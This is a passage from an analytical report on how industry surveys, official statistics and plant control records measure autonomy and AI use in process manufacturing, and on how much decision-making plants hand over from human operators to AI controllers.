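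Because ARC asked about the best plant, its respondents should have given higher ratings than people judging their operations as a whole. Yet the typical answer in ARC's 2020 survey was level 3, while nearly a third of Schneider's respondents chose level 5 five years later. Plants may have changed a great deal in those five years, but the two samples are also very different.

### What respondents understood by autonomy

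Yokogawa commissioned a second survey in September 2021. Omdia collected answers from 534 people at 390 companies, all with at least 1,000 employees, in the United States, Germany, Saudi Arabia, China, Japan, India and South-East Asia. Only 62% of the respondents worked for manufacturers or other end users, according to Yokogawa's *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing*. The others worked for systems integrators or equipment makers, which supply technology to plants.

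Yokogawa's published results do not repeat the question about levels, so readers cannot tell from them whether firms were on course for the 2023 forecasts. Omdia instead asked, "What is the state of industrial autonomy in your company today?" Of the respondents, 51% said they were scaling it across several facilities or business functions, and 19% said they had deployed it in at least one. None said their company was not considering it.

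Another question shows what the respondents had in mind. Omdia offered four descriptions of industrial autonomy and asked which best matched their understanding of how it could apply to their business:

- 58% chose extensive automation that also augments human tasks, helps with decisions and adapts to changing conditions.
- 29% chose a self-governing system that needs little or no human intervention.
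- 12% chose a natural extension of their digital transformation efforts.
- 1% saw no practical application.

The most popular description would also fit an AI controller in advisory mode. Only the 29% chose a description that clearly implies closed-loop mode. The 51% who were scaling up industrial autonomy may therefore have delegated very few decisions, and the "business functions" might not involve production.

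The survey also asked about particular applications, including two in process control. About 65% of respondents said their companies had implemented adaptive advanced process control at one or more sites, and just over half said the same of "AI-enhanced process optimization". The second question is unusual in mentioning both AI and the process, but it does not specify whether the AI changes the settings or only recommends changes.

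Tsuyoshi Abe, a Yokogawa executive, noticed that maintenance, supply chains and environmental sustainability all ranked ahead of process control. *Sustainability and Industrial Autonomy Converge* (Abe, 2022) suggests that plants with the latest control systems may already have many of the necessary tools, and gives Yokogawa's own product as an example. Abe says that an autonomous system can suggest changes or make them itself. Under that definition, a plant could introduce autonomy without moving any decision from an operator to a machine.

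### Surveys that ask about AI by name

Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 140 manufacturers, including process plants and makers of separate items. Deloitte sells consulting services, some of them to manufacturers adopting AI. Of the respondents, 42% reported using machine learning or deep learning, 40% generative or agentic AI, and 18% "Physical AI / closed-loop systems".

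The 18% amounts to about 25 firms. The category is also mixed, because "physical AI" usually refers to robots and other machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. A car-parts factory could count because a robot picks parts from a bin, even if people choose every temperature and pressure in the paint shop. If respondents read the category as Deloitte intended, 18% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of these firms with an AI controller in closed loop.

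A firm also counts in full if it uses such a system on only one production line. Deloitte found that firms had scaled only about one in five of their AI use cases consistently across sites or the whole enterprise, while 57% used AI somewhere in production. The gap between 57% and 18% suggests that most AI in production predicts, inspects or advises, although Deloitte did not report the overlap. Caution is one possible explanation, since 79% of respondents named disruption to operations as a risk.

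Rootstock, which sells business planning software to manufacturers, asked more directly what role people want AI to play. The polling firm Researchscape surveyed 369 manufacturers for Rootstock between October and December 2024, all with at least 100 employees and based in the United States, Britain or Canada. Rootstock's *State of AI in Manufacturing* (2025) defines copilots as AI that helps people and leaves them "in control of final decisions", and agents as fully autonomous AI that performs tasks without human intervention. In the survey, 53% preferred copilots, 22% preferred agents and 25% were unsure.

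These definitions are close to advisory mode and closed-loop mode, but the question is about preference. A manager may prefer copilots and still run an AI controller that changes setpoints by itself. Many respondents may not have had process control in mind. Only 20% said their organizations used AI for process optimization, compared with 28% each for inventory management and customer service. Raj Badarinath, Rootstock's chief product and marketing officer, suggests in Smart Industry's *New survey says manufacturers prefer AI copilots over autonomous agents* that leaders and frontline workers may see AI's role differently. The published results do not separate the two groups.

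Rootstock's *2026 State of Manufacturing Technology Survey* (2026), a later survey of 520 people who lead digital transformation at manufacturers, found that 36% were using AI for process optimization or planned to deploy more of it there. It gives no update on copilots and agents.

Analytics Insight's *AI Adoption in Manufacturing Reaches an Inflection Point in 2026* (2026) covers 500 respondents, including managers in industries that make separate items (cars, electronics and industrial equipment). It found that 62% of respondents were testing or planning to deploy AI agents that can make decisions autonomously. Since testing and planning share one category, the 62% is weak evidence of current use. An agent that reorders components would presumably count, as would one that controls a machine.

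### AI, automation and the people who remain

The table sorts the main questions by what they measure.

| Survey | What respondents reported | AI or any automation? | Information about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric, 2026 | Level from 0 to 5 | Any automation | Only the human role implied by each level |
| Yokogawa, 2020 | Level from 0 to 5 | Any, though higher levels require autonomous components | Only the human role implied by each level |
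| Yokogawa, 2020 | How far decision-making is automated | Any automation | None on approval or override |
| Yokogawa, 2020 | Which activities run unattended | Any automation | Whether people are present |
| Yokogawa, 2021 | Use of AI-enhanced process optimization | AI | None |
| ARC Advisory Group, 2020 | Level from 0 to 5 for five segments | Any automation | Only the human role implied by each level |
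| Deloitte, 2026 | Use of physical AI or closed-loop systems | AI | Possible absence of prior approval |
| Rootstock, 2024 | Preference for copilots or agents | AI | Who respondents want to make the final decision |

Schneider and Yokogawa also asked about AI in the surveys that produced their autonomy levels, but in separate questions about the future. In Schneider's survey, 49% of executives said AI would do the most to speed up progress towards autonomy. In Yokogawa's 2020 survey, 42% planned to invest significantly in AI over the next three years. Neither answer shows how much of the reported autonomy came from AI.

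Accounts of the surveys can blur the difference further. Schneider Electric lists "organizational resistance" among the barriers to autonomy, at 27%. Soyka, writing about the same survey, describes the 27% as "resistance to AI". The 27% could include both managers who object to closing a control room and managers who distrust a machine-learning model.

None of the published questions covers whether an operator approves an AI controller's setpoints, how long the operator has to override one, or how often anyone does. Yokogawa's 2021 survey did cover what would happen to the operators. For each of eight jobs, including control room operator, at most 8% of respondents thought industrial autonomy would reduce or eliminate the need for the role. On average across the eight jobs, 40% expected some retraining and 28% expected extensive retraining. Managers evidently expected people to stay in the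 control room, but the results do not show which decisions they would still make.

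## What do official and academic surveys count?

Statistics offices and research institutes ask what share of a factory's machines control themselves, or whether a firm uses a particular type of AI. They rarely ask firms to rate their own autonomy. Some samples are very large, such as the 148,000 enterprises that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, covered in 2021. But these surveys count machines and firms rather than decisions, so a plant can delegate a decision to AI without changing either count.

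### A German count of self-controlling equipment

One German survey asked directly about the control of production equipment. In spring 2016, interviewers for the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) and the economic research centre ZEW telephoned 2,032 establishments (individual workplaces such as a factory or an office). *IAB-ZEW-Labor Market 4.0-Establishment Survey* (Hanebrink, Lehmer and Müller, 2021) describes the survey's design and lists every variable.

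The interviewers asked each establishment to divide its production equipment into three groups: manually controlled, indirectly controlled and self-controlling. They also asked for the split in 2011, five years earlier, and the split it expected in 2021. A factory with one self-controlling line and nine manual ones could report 10% of its equipment as self-controlling, instead of picking a single level for the whole site.

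The respondents were also reasonably well placed to know. Interviewers asked first for someone in technical management, but owners, general managers and heads of production or finance could also answer, and the data set includes a code for sales managers. Respondents' recollections of 2011 are presumably less reliable than their figures for 2016, and their figures for 2021 are forecasts.

IAB drew a random sample from 2.9 million registered establishments, grouped by region, size and type of business. Interviewers contacted 6,457 and completed interviews with 31.5% of them. The low response rate would matter most if firms with little automation had refused because the subject seemed irrelevant to them. Of the 1,005 firms that refused for lack of interest, interviewers asked 176 whether this was why, and 81% said it was not. Hanebrink and colleagues conclude that the bias should be low. The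 check is sensible but limited, because it covered only a small share of these firms and many others refused for different reasons.

The three categories are harder to apply to a process plant. Under conventional control, the distillation column could be called self-controlling, because nobody touches the valve, or indirectly controlled, because a person types in the setpoint. If the manager calls it self-controlling, the answer stays the same when an AI controller takes over choosing the setpoint, and none of the variables refers to AI.

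The shares are also ambiguous. Hanebrink and colleagues list the question under "capital investment/stock" but don't specify whether a share refers to the number of machines or to their value. The two could differ widely for a chemical plant with one expensive column and forty cheap pumps.

The process industries are also hard to pick out. Apart from makers of computers and electronics, the survey sorts producers into two main groups. By their industry codes, refineries and chemical and drug makers are in the "knowledge-intensive" group with car makers and machine builders. Food plants, paper mills and steelworks are in the other, with farms and construction firms. The institutes aimed for at least 50 interviews in each combination of region, size and sector. They met that target for both groups, so at least 800 of the interviews were with producers, but it is unclear how many of those producers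 run a continuous process.

A less conspicuous question may be more useful for studying oversight. Interviewers asked how the time employees spent on each of several activities had changed since 2011 and would change by 2021. One activity was monitoring or controlling machines, plants or technical processes, so a researcher could test whether people spent less time watching the equipment in establishments where the self-controlling share had grown. This would measure the time people spend on oversight but not their authority, since an operator who approves every setpoint and one who can only watch may both spend eight hours at the screen.

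The data report, published in August 2021, documents only the survey's first wave. It contains the questions but not the answers, and researchers have to apply to IAB's research data centre to use the data. IAB lists the survey as repeating every five years. A second wave with the same question would show whether the forecasts for 2021 came true. The vendors' surveys have not shown this for their own forecasts.

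### Eurostat and the machines that move

Eurostat's yearly survey on enterprises' use of information technology includes questions specifically about AI. National statistics offices collect the data from enterprises with at least ten people. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), which reports the 2021 results, defines AI as technology that uses data to "predict, recommend or decide, with varying levels of autonomy". Under that definition, a firm counts as an AI user whether its AI runs in advisory mode or closed-loop mode.

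Eurostat counts an enterprise as an AI user if it uses at least one of seven types of AI. OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter in a report on the EU's AI plans, gives Eurostat's 2024 figures for manufacturers. The examples in the last column only illustrate what a plant might report.

| Type of AI | Share of EU manufacturers, 2024 | Possible example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing written language | 4.6% | Searching old maintenance reports |
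| Generating language | 3.5% | Drafting a shift report |
| Automating workflows or assisting in decisions | 3.2% | Routing orders, or perhaps an AI controller |
| Recognising speech | 2.9% | Dictating inspection notes |
| Recognising images | 2.7% | Spotting faulty welds |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 2.7% | Predicting a pump failure, or perhaps an AI controller |
| Moving machines through autonomous decisions | 1.5% | A driverless forklift |
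| At least one of these | 10.6% | |

Only the last type mentions autonomy. In the wording the OECD reproduces, it covers AI "enabling physical movement of machines via autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings", such as autonomous robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. A firm with one driverless forklift would answer yes, but a manager who runs an AI controller on a distillation column would have good reason to answer no. The controller decides without approval to move a steam valve, but nothing on the column observes its surroundings and travels through them.

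The AI controller fits better under workflows and decisions. That category covers both automating a task and assisting a person, so a firm gives the same answer whether the controller sets the temperature to 92.6 °C or only recommends it. Neither the 1.5% nor the 3.2% can therefore be used as an estimate of closed-loop process control.

For the item about moving machines, Spain's statistics office, INE, reports 9.76% for firms with 10 to 49 people, 13.35% for those with 50 to 249, and 23.81% for larger ones. These are probably percentages of the firms that already use AI, across all industries, which would explain why they are far higher than the EU's 1.5%. As a share of manufacturers that already use AI, the EU figure would be about 14%.

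### AI in production

Eurostat also asks firms that use AI what they use it for, and lists production processes as one of the purposes. According to the OECD, 26% of the manufacturers that used AI in 2024 used it to optimize production, or 2.8% of all manufacturers. This is the official figure closest to process control, but it also covers predictive maintenance, quality control, robots and drones. For example, it includes a manufacturer that uses an AI camera to reject dented cans, even if the AI doesn't choose any setpoints.

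If respondents classified their systems correctly, at most 2.8% of EU manufacturers had an AI controller running production in either mode in 2024. The real share could be slightly higher if some firms bought control packages that included AI but did not think of it as AI.

In 2021, about 7% of EU manufacturers used AI, and Eurostat reports that 40% of those used it for production processes. That works out to 2.8% of all EU manufacturers, about the same share as in 2024. The share using any AI rose by about half over the same period, so most of the growth seems to have come from firms that used AI for something other than production. The comparison is approximate because rounding could hide a small change in either direction, and the OECD words the production category a little differently from Eurostat.

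This is a good reason not to read too much into the newest headline figures, which are much higher. In 2025, 20.0% of EU enterprises across all sectors used AI, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share in Germany rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a share of 55% in Finland, up 17 percentage points in a year. The use of AI in production has very likely grown since 2024 too. But these totals cover every sector and every type of AI, so a bakery that drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a refinery that lets AI control its setpoints.

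Industry makes a large difference. The OECD gives the share of all enterprises in an industry that used AI to optimize production in 2024:

- Petroleum: 10.7%
- Pharmaceuticals: 7.6%
- Electronics: 6.0%
- Transport equipment: 5.9%
- Electrical equipment: 5.1%

The top two are process industries, where advanced process control is already common. This fits the idea that AI comes first to plants with many sensors and existing control software. However, food processing and basic metals also run continuous processes, and they make little use of AI of any kind (7% and 9%). The petroleum figure needs some caution because the chapter's notes list the industry's 2024 data as missing for two other AI questions. The OECD also wanted to compare continuous production with making separate items, but found that sufficiently detailed statistics do not exist.

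Enterprise size matters even more. Of the 1.5 million enterprises that the 2021 survey represents, about 83% have fewer than 50 people and only 3% have 250 or more. Across all sectors, 28% of large enterprises used AI and a third of those used it in production, which works out to about 9% of large enterprises. The same calculation gives about 1% for small ones. The survey counts each enterprise once, however much it produces, so the average mostly describes small firms. If large manufacturers were as far ahead of small ones as large enterprises were in general, the share of Europe's industrial output made with some help from AI was well above 2.8%.

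Counting enterprises can also overstate AI use because, as in Deloitte's survey, a company counts even if it uses AI on only one production line. Eurostat's figures don't show whether that line makes all of the company's output or a thousandth of it.

### Asking who decides

At least one official survey has asked firms whether people or machines make the decisions. The European Commission published it in October 2026 as part of Eurobarometer, its series of opinion surveys. Of the small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms surveyed, 42% used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers organize work. Most said people still make the decisions, and only 2% fully automate them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

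The survey covered the management of work and staff. The most common uses were customer service (47% of users), monitoring performance (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). The 2% therefore can't be applied to process control, where firms have let machines act without approval for decades. Managers who would never let software schedule staff may still let it adjust a process setting such as reflux. The survey does show that an official questionnaire can include a question about who decides, and that firms will answer it.

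Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, added an experiment to ZEW's quarterly survey of German businesses to measure how much managers care about checking what AI produces. ZEW posted questionnaires to the chief executives of 11,748 firms between June and August 2026, and 1,435 eligible firms (about 12%) replied. Of these, 667 (46.5%) were manufacturers, and the rest were in information technology, media and services such as tax advice.

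Each manager read about a long-term need for extra capacity. About half, chosen at random, read that the work was standardized, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The rest read that it required judgement, such as interpreting information or handling difficult enquiries. The managers then rated how important it would be to them that a person critically checks the AI's output.

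On a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important), 1,359 firms gave a valid answer. About 630 of them were manufacturers, if manufacturers answered at the same rate as other firms. The average rating was 4.32 for the standardized work and 4.47 for the complex work.

An increase of 0.15 is small, but an average of 4.32 left little room for more. The description of the task had a much larger effect on managers' stated likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a junior employee. That likelihood averaged 3.21 for standardized work and was 0.54 points lower for complex work, after adjusting for differences between firms and respondents. Managers thus wanted a human check on even the simplest work, and harder work mainly made them less willing to use AI.

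Firms that already used more types of AI rated review as slightly more important, by about 0.06 points for each additional type. Experience may make managers more careful, or careful firms may adopt more AI. The result does not support the idea that firms stop caring about review as they get used to it. Rost and Stephany found no significant difference between manufacturers and other firms in how the type of task affected the demand for review.

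All of this concerns office work and stated preferences. The managers answered about a hypothetical situation, and nobody checked whether their firms review anything. Review also works differently for a process than for a document. A person can read an AI-written recommendation before it goes to a customer, but a setpoint sent in closed-loop mode has already changed the column by the time anyone reads it. A plant manager who ticked 5 might mean that an operator should approve every change, or that an engineer should look through the log once a week.

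## Why do the surveys disagree?

In 2024, about 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI to optimize production. A year later, 31% of energy and chemicals executives said their operations were fully autonomous. These figures can both be right because the surveys asked different questions of different people. The sponsors' calculations also make the results look more comparable than they are.

Surveys of AI use in general vary just as widely. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists earlier studies, including one in which fewer than 6% of US firms used AI in 2018 and another in which more than 50% had invested in it by 2025–26. Much of that gap must be real growth, but the studies also measured different things. The earlier figure counts firms that used one of five named technologies, while the later one counts firms that had invested in AI and comes from a survey of corporate executives.

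### Levels are ranks, not amounts

The best-known percentage in this field is the "70% autonomy" that Schneider Electric (2026) got by dividing the average rating, 3.52, by five. That makes sense only if the scale starts at zero. ARC Advisory Group's own questionnaire did offer level 0 as an answer, and Jenkins describes the scale in the Schneider survey as running from 0 to 5. But the notes to Schneider's March announcement call it a five-step hierarchy. If the executives could choose only levels 1 to 5, the average lies less far up the scale:

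$$\frac{3.52 - 1}{5 - 1} = 63\%$$

On that reckoning, a plant with nothing more advanced than PID loops drops from 40% autonomous to 25%.

ARC's levels only give an order, so neither 70% nor 63% is a share of decisions or of anything else. The definitions put level 4 above level 3 but don't specify how far above. That distance would be hard to define, because the step from 1 to 2 puts a formula in control of a valve, while the step from 4 to 5 may remove people from the site. Suppose the last step counts for three times as much as each of the others, so that full autonomy scores 7 instead of 5. If 31% of respondents chose the top level, the average becomes 4.14 out of 7, or 59%, even though no plant has changed. The new spacing can also change how companies rank. A company with plants at levels 2 and 5 ties with one whose plants are at 3 and 4 on the original scale, but leads by 4.5 to 3.5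 on the new one.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the driving automation levels for cars, calls fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 incorrect because a level records who does what. It also rejects the idea that a higher level is better or more sophisticated. Industrial scales, however, are meant to measure progress, so it is fair to treat their levels as ranks. Averaging ranks is a common shortcut that does little harm if readers recognize it as one. Expressing autonomy as a percentage does more harm. A supply chain survey by the consultancy Accenture, described in SupplyChainBrain's *How AI-Driven Autonomy Is Reinventing Supply Chains*, used a 0% to 100% scale from the start and found a median of 16%. On that scale, a score of 70% means that AI recommends and people make the final decision.

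The March announcement makes a second conversion in its headline, turning a share of organizations into a share of operations. It opens with "close to a third of operations already fully autonomous". Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy* (2026) words this more carefully, reporting that 31% of organizations worldwide "report operating at Full Autonomy". The two shares would match only if autonomous firms were as large as the others. If each were a tenth of the size, that 31% of firms would run 4% of operations, and if each were ten times the size, they would run 82%.

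The forecast also changed as it was repeated. In the survey, 47% of respondents aim for full autonomy within five years, but a sector heading described this as "almost 50% full automation by 2030". Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* then reported that executives expect half of their sectors to be fully automated, although respondents were asked about their own organizations.

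Firm size makes a similar difference in official statistics. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%.

### One day at the column, counted several ways

Suppose someone did count the decisions made at the distillation column on a hypothetical day. Conventional controllers move the valves 86,400 times, once a second. The AI controller changes setpoints 288 times, once every five minutes. The operator changes 12 setpoints. Just before midnight, a supervisor decides to shut the column down because a pump seal is leaking.

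| What is counted | Conventional controllers | AI controller | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 86,701 decisions | 99.65% | 0.33% | 0.015% |
| The 301 decisions above the valve level | none | 96% | 4% |
| The 300 setpoint changes | none | 96% | 4% |
| The shutdown decision | none | none | 100% |

Machines made more than 99.98% of all decisions, but that figure doesn't show how much was delegated to AI. It would stay at 99.98% without the AI controller if the operator still made 12 changes, and plants could have reported it decades ago. AI made 0.3% of all decisions and 96% of those above the valve level, so accurate figures for the same day can make its role look small or large.

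AI's share of decisions can also change easily while its work stays the same. If the valve controllers ran every five seconds instead of every second, AI's share of all decisions would rise from 0.3% to 1.6%. If 200 of its 288 changes were too small to matter and the plant left them out of the count, its share of decisions above the valve level would fall to 87%. If the operator had to approve every change, people would have made all 301 of those decisions, though the column's temperatures might be exactly the same.

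The 96% figure also doesn't measure how well people were watching. The operator's 12 changes might have corrected 12 bad moves by the AI controller, or they might have been unrelated to it.

Weighting each decision by its consequences would reflect that a shutdown matters more than a small valve adjustment, but the result depends mostly on how often shutdowns happen and on prices that somebody has to make up. Suppose a valve adjustment is worth one cent, a setpoint change $20 and the shutdown $500,000. The supervisor then made 99% of that day's decisions by value, and AI made 1%. On the next ordinary day, with no shutdown, AI's share is 84%. Over a year with two shutdowns, it is about 60%.

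That $500,000 price is hard to defend. Shutting down was worth far more if the seal was about to fail and start a fire, but it wasted the money if the seal would have lasted until the next planned maintenance. A supervisor who looks at the seal and decides to keep running has made an equally important decision, which may leave no record. The values of separate decisions also can't simply be added together. No single valve move matters much, but the column would soon be in trouble without any of them, and 288 individually harmless setpoint changes can move a process to the edge of its limits. The day's count also leaves out what was arguably the most important decision, made months ago by the engineer who set those limits.

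Counting hours instead of decisions can also mislead, because it gives little weight to start-up and shutdown. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' slides *Towards Autonomous Operations* (2022) show both as manual at the first two levels of automation, even where advanced process control runs the plant the rest of the time. Wiese, at ABB, also puts start-up at level 0. A plant that runs itself for 355 days a year and needs ten days of manual start-up and shutdown is 97% autonomous when measured by time, but temperatures and flows change most during those ten days, and operators have the most to do.

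### Small changes of wording

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a change in the US Census Bureau's survey. Until October 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that measured use rose from about 10% to 17%. The jump came from the new wording rather than a burst of adoption, because firms could now report the AI they already had in marketing and administration.

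European figures suggest that even 17% is low for such a broad question. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it for production. Applying that relationship to the United States predicted 34% for early 2025, twice the share measured with the new question later that year. The St. Louis Fed thinks part of the difference comes from the European practice of listing eight AI technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would overlook when asked a single general question. Similarly, a refinery manager who answers no to "Do you use AI?" might tick a box marked "self-adjusting process control".

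*The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) points out that yes-or-no questions also give an occasional trial the same weight as a core production system. It warns that firms can over-report or under-report their use of AI, depending on what they understand the term to mean.

Two careful readers can disagree about what the same autonomy levels require, even though such levels look more precise. ARC Advisory Group illustrates level 4 with a system that switches to a standby pump. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, reworks ARC's levels for WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that run process plants. In its example, traditional control is level 2 and model predictive control brings the plant to level 3. To reach level 4, the control system must also recognise start-up and shutdown and handle most of the steps itself. At level 5, every unit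 runs autonomously from one planned shutdown to the next, and equipment breakdowns never stop the plant unexpectedly.

The executives probably meant something looser than that definition. If they had used it, their answers would mean that nearly a third of them run plants that never break down without warning.

People understand the word "autonomy" differently. In Yokogawa's 2021 survey, twice as many respondents took it to mean extensive automation that helps people as took it to mean a system that governs itself. SAE International stopped using "autonomous" because the term, once used for systems with the authority to make their own decisions, had come to mean almost any automated function. Even reports on a single survey can use the term inconsistently. Soyka, writing about the Schneider results, describes automated systems as ones that offer alerts and preset actions for a person to choose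 from, and autonomous systems as ones that don't need a person to carry out their decisions. A PID loop moves a valve without human approval, so it would count as autonomous under Soyka's definition, but ARC's ladder places it at level 2 and starts autonomous systems at level 4.

### Who answers and who pays

An executive, a plant manager and a night-shift operator may rate the same column differently, because the executive knows which software the company bought while the operator knows whether it was switched on last night. Most of the vendors' surveys draw more on the executive's kind of knowledge. In Yokogawa's 2021 survey, just under half of the respondents managed operations, projects or plants, and the rest were IT or corporate managers. Seniority could also bias the answers, since people who approved an expensive project have some reason to think it worked. In the same survey, 38%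 said the chief executive makes the final decision on plant autonomy, and 26% said the plant or operations manager does.

There is good evidence that managers are poor judges of their own firms. In *Management Practice and Productivity*, Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007) studied more than 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in Europe, the United States and Asia. Interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 management practices, without knowing how the firm was performing. The plant managers they interviewed didn't know how the scoring worked. The scores correlated with productivity, profitability and growth, and a second interviewer could reproduce them by talking to a different manager at the same firm. At the end of the interview, each manager rated the firm's overall management on the same scale, excluding their own performance to avoid false modesty.

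Those self-ratings correlated poorly with the interviewers' scores and with the firm's results, in every region and for well-managed and badly managed firms alike. Automation is less vague than management quality, since a manager can check whether a controller exists. But asking managers to rate their "autonomous maturity" is more like asking them to rate their management than asking them to count controllers. Bloom and colleagues suspected that most firms never compare themselves with others, and a manager who has seen only one control room has little idea what a rating of 3 means elsewhere.

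Self-reports of technology use can err in either direction, so a weak correlation with actual use doesn't show that people overstate it. *Cyberoception* (2025) summarises studies that compared people's accounts of their smartphone use with the phones' logs. People overestimated how often they made calls and sent messages, but several studies found that they underestimated their total screen time. Subtracting a standard amount from every self-rating therefore wouldn't correct the errors. A manager may overstate what a new AI system does and forget hundreds of old control loops that run unnoticed.

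Surveying workers instead of managers would not resolve the disagreement. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' reports of using generative AI with firms' reports of using any AI across Europe in 2024. The two broadly agreed, but in Slovenia firms reported about as much AI as in Germany and Austria, while workers reported roughly half as much. In some groups, workers reported less AI than their firms did, probably because it runs in the background where they can't see it. An AI controller that sends setpoints straight to the PID loops is one such system. In other groups, workers reported more AI than their firms did, probably because they had started using it on their own.

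Survey questions about levels also seldom separate owning a system from using it. The car standard deliberately rates the design. According to SAE International, a level 3 car is still level 3 when its driver has fallen asleep and nobody is ready to take over. That rule is sensible for classifying products, but using it to measure delegation would mean counting an AI controller that a plant's operators had turned off. Pilot projects raise a similar problem. ADNOC Refining tested AI-driven operation on one hydrotreater, a unit that removes sulphur and other impurities, and Soyka reports that the trial validated a "semi-autonomous to fully autonomous" way of running it. An executive with one such unit and forty ordinary ones could honestly report almost any level.

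Sponsors can also influence survey results. A company that sells automation chooses whom to survey, which scale to use and which result to put first, and all three can shape the outcome without anyone altering the data. It may be tempted to make customers look advanced or behind, since a customer who feels behind is at least as useful to the seller as one who feels advanced. Schneider used the same data for both purposes. In India, it presented the country as a leader. In Britain, where only about two executives had claimed full autonomy, Automation Magazine carried a company statement that the UK "trails many of its global peers" and that the priority is to scale up deployment. Devan Pillay, who heads the Schneider business that serves these industries, told Soyka that the ratings were higher than expected, which would have been a good reason to check some of them by visiting plants.

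### Outside estimates and old forecasts

People who know the industry tend to place it at a lower level than the newest survey does. In November 2025, for example, Schneider Electric's own statement put the global energy sector at level 1 or 2. That statement cannot also describe the people surveyed, whose reported average was 3.52. If half of them had chosen level 2 or lower, and 31% level 5, the average could not have exceeded 3.31 even with everyone else at level 4. Either the respondents' companies are unusually advanced, or the respondents rate them more generously than Schneider rates the sector.

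Wiese puts plant operation "somewhere between levels 2 and 3", but these levels come from automated driving and don't match ARC's. Neither Wiese's estimate nor Schneider's statement comes with a method, so both are informed opinions, not measurements.

In 2020, opinion and self-ratings were much closer. ManufacturingTomorrow's *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations* (2020) put most process companies at the "Automated" level or below. In Yokogawa's survey that summer, 60% of respondents placed themselves at level 2 or lower, and the average was 2.2. The large gap appears only with the 2025 ratings. Some of the rise since 2020 is surely progress, but a rise of 1.3 levels in five years would be remarkable in an industry where, as Wiese says, the amount of installed equipment makes change slow. Differences in the scale and the respondents probably explain more of the rise than progress does.

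In Yokogawa's survey, 83% of respondents also expected to be at level 3 or higher by 2023. The question hasn't been repeated, so the forecast can only be checked indirectly. Yokogawa's full definitions of those levels require components that learn. Yet in 2024, only about 11% of enterprises in the EU petroleum industry used AI to optimize production, the highest share of any industry. Some gap was to be expected, because Yokogawa surveyed decision-makers worldwide and the EU figure includes small firms, but those differences alone can't explain one this wide. Either the forecast was badly wrong or many respondents didn't have learning systems in mind.

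Yokogawa interpreted its own follow-up survey more optimistically. It compared the 30% of companies with semi-autonomous or autonomous operations in 2020 with the 70% that had deployed "industrial autonomy" at least somewhere in 2021, and called the difference an acceleration. But the question had changed, and the second survey excluded smaller companies and included technology suppliers. These differences explain more of the rise from 30% to 70% in about fifteen months than changes in the plants do.

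### What the answers are still good for

A survey that repeats the same question to the same kind of people can show change even if every answer is too high. If managers overstate their level by half a step each time, the error cancels out when the results are compared. In the American figures, for example, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 7% in early 2025 to 10% late in the year under the old wording. That rise is more believable than the jump to 17% under the new wording. This method assumes that the exaggeration stays constant, which may not hold if more executives want to call their operations "autonomous".

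Survey rankings can be more reliable than absolute figures. The St. Louis Fed found that European countries with a high share of firms using AI in production also tend to have a high share using it for any purpose, although the second share is about five times the first. Comparisons within one person's answers are even more reliable. When ARC's respondents rated production above maintenance, each presumably applied the same idea of autonomy to both. Surveys are also the natural way to learn about plans, worries and preferences, which machines don't record.

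A narrower survey question would help measure delegation itself. One example is "Last month, did an AI system change a setpoint on any of your units without an operator's approval?" This wording leaves respondents little room to apply their own definitions of autonomy. A plant manager could answer yes or no, and someone could check the answer against the control system's records.

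## What can plant records show that surveys cannot?

A plant's control system records which controllers were on, what they did and when somebody stepped in. Most of this is stored in the historian, a database of measurements and settings over time, and the event log, which lists alarms, operator actions and configuration changes. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to analysing process data, explains that engineers can use the historian to check whether a PID loop was in automatic or manual and whether advanced process control was on. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on what an executive understands by "autonomous".

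Plant records show the same "on" status for a predictive controller and an AI controller. Someone who knows the plant has to say which it is, so records can correct a survey but can't replace it.

### Five measures

Each of these measures applies to one decision, such as the tray setpoint on the distillation column, over a stated period.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Service factor (share of time in closed-loop mode) | $\dfrac{\text{hours in closed-loop mode}}{\text{hours the process was running}}$ |
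| Acceptance rate | $\dfrac{\text{recommendations operators accepted}}{\text{recommendations issued}}$ |
| Override rate | $\dfrac{\text{closed-loop changes operators overrode}}{\text{closed-loop changes made}}$ |
| Manual changes per shift | $\dfrac{\text{setpoints operators typed in}}{\text{number of shifts}}$ |
| Alarm-to-action time | $\text{median of }(t_{\text{first corrective action}} - t_{\text{alarm}})$ |

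If an alarm sounds at 14:02, and the operator silences it at 14:03 and lowers the setpoint at 14:10, the alarm-to-action time is eight minutes, because silencing an alarm does not count as acting on it. An alarm that nobody acts on has no alarm-to-action time, so a plant that ignores its hardest alarms could still report a short median time. The plant should therefore also report the number of unanswered alarms.

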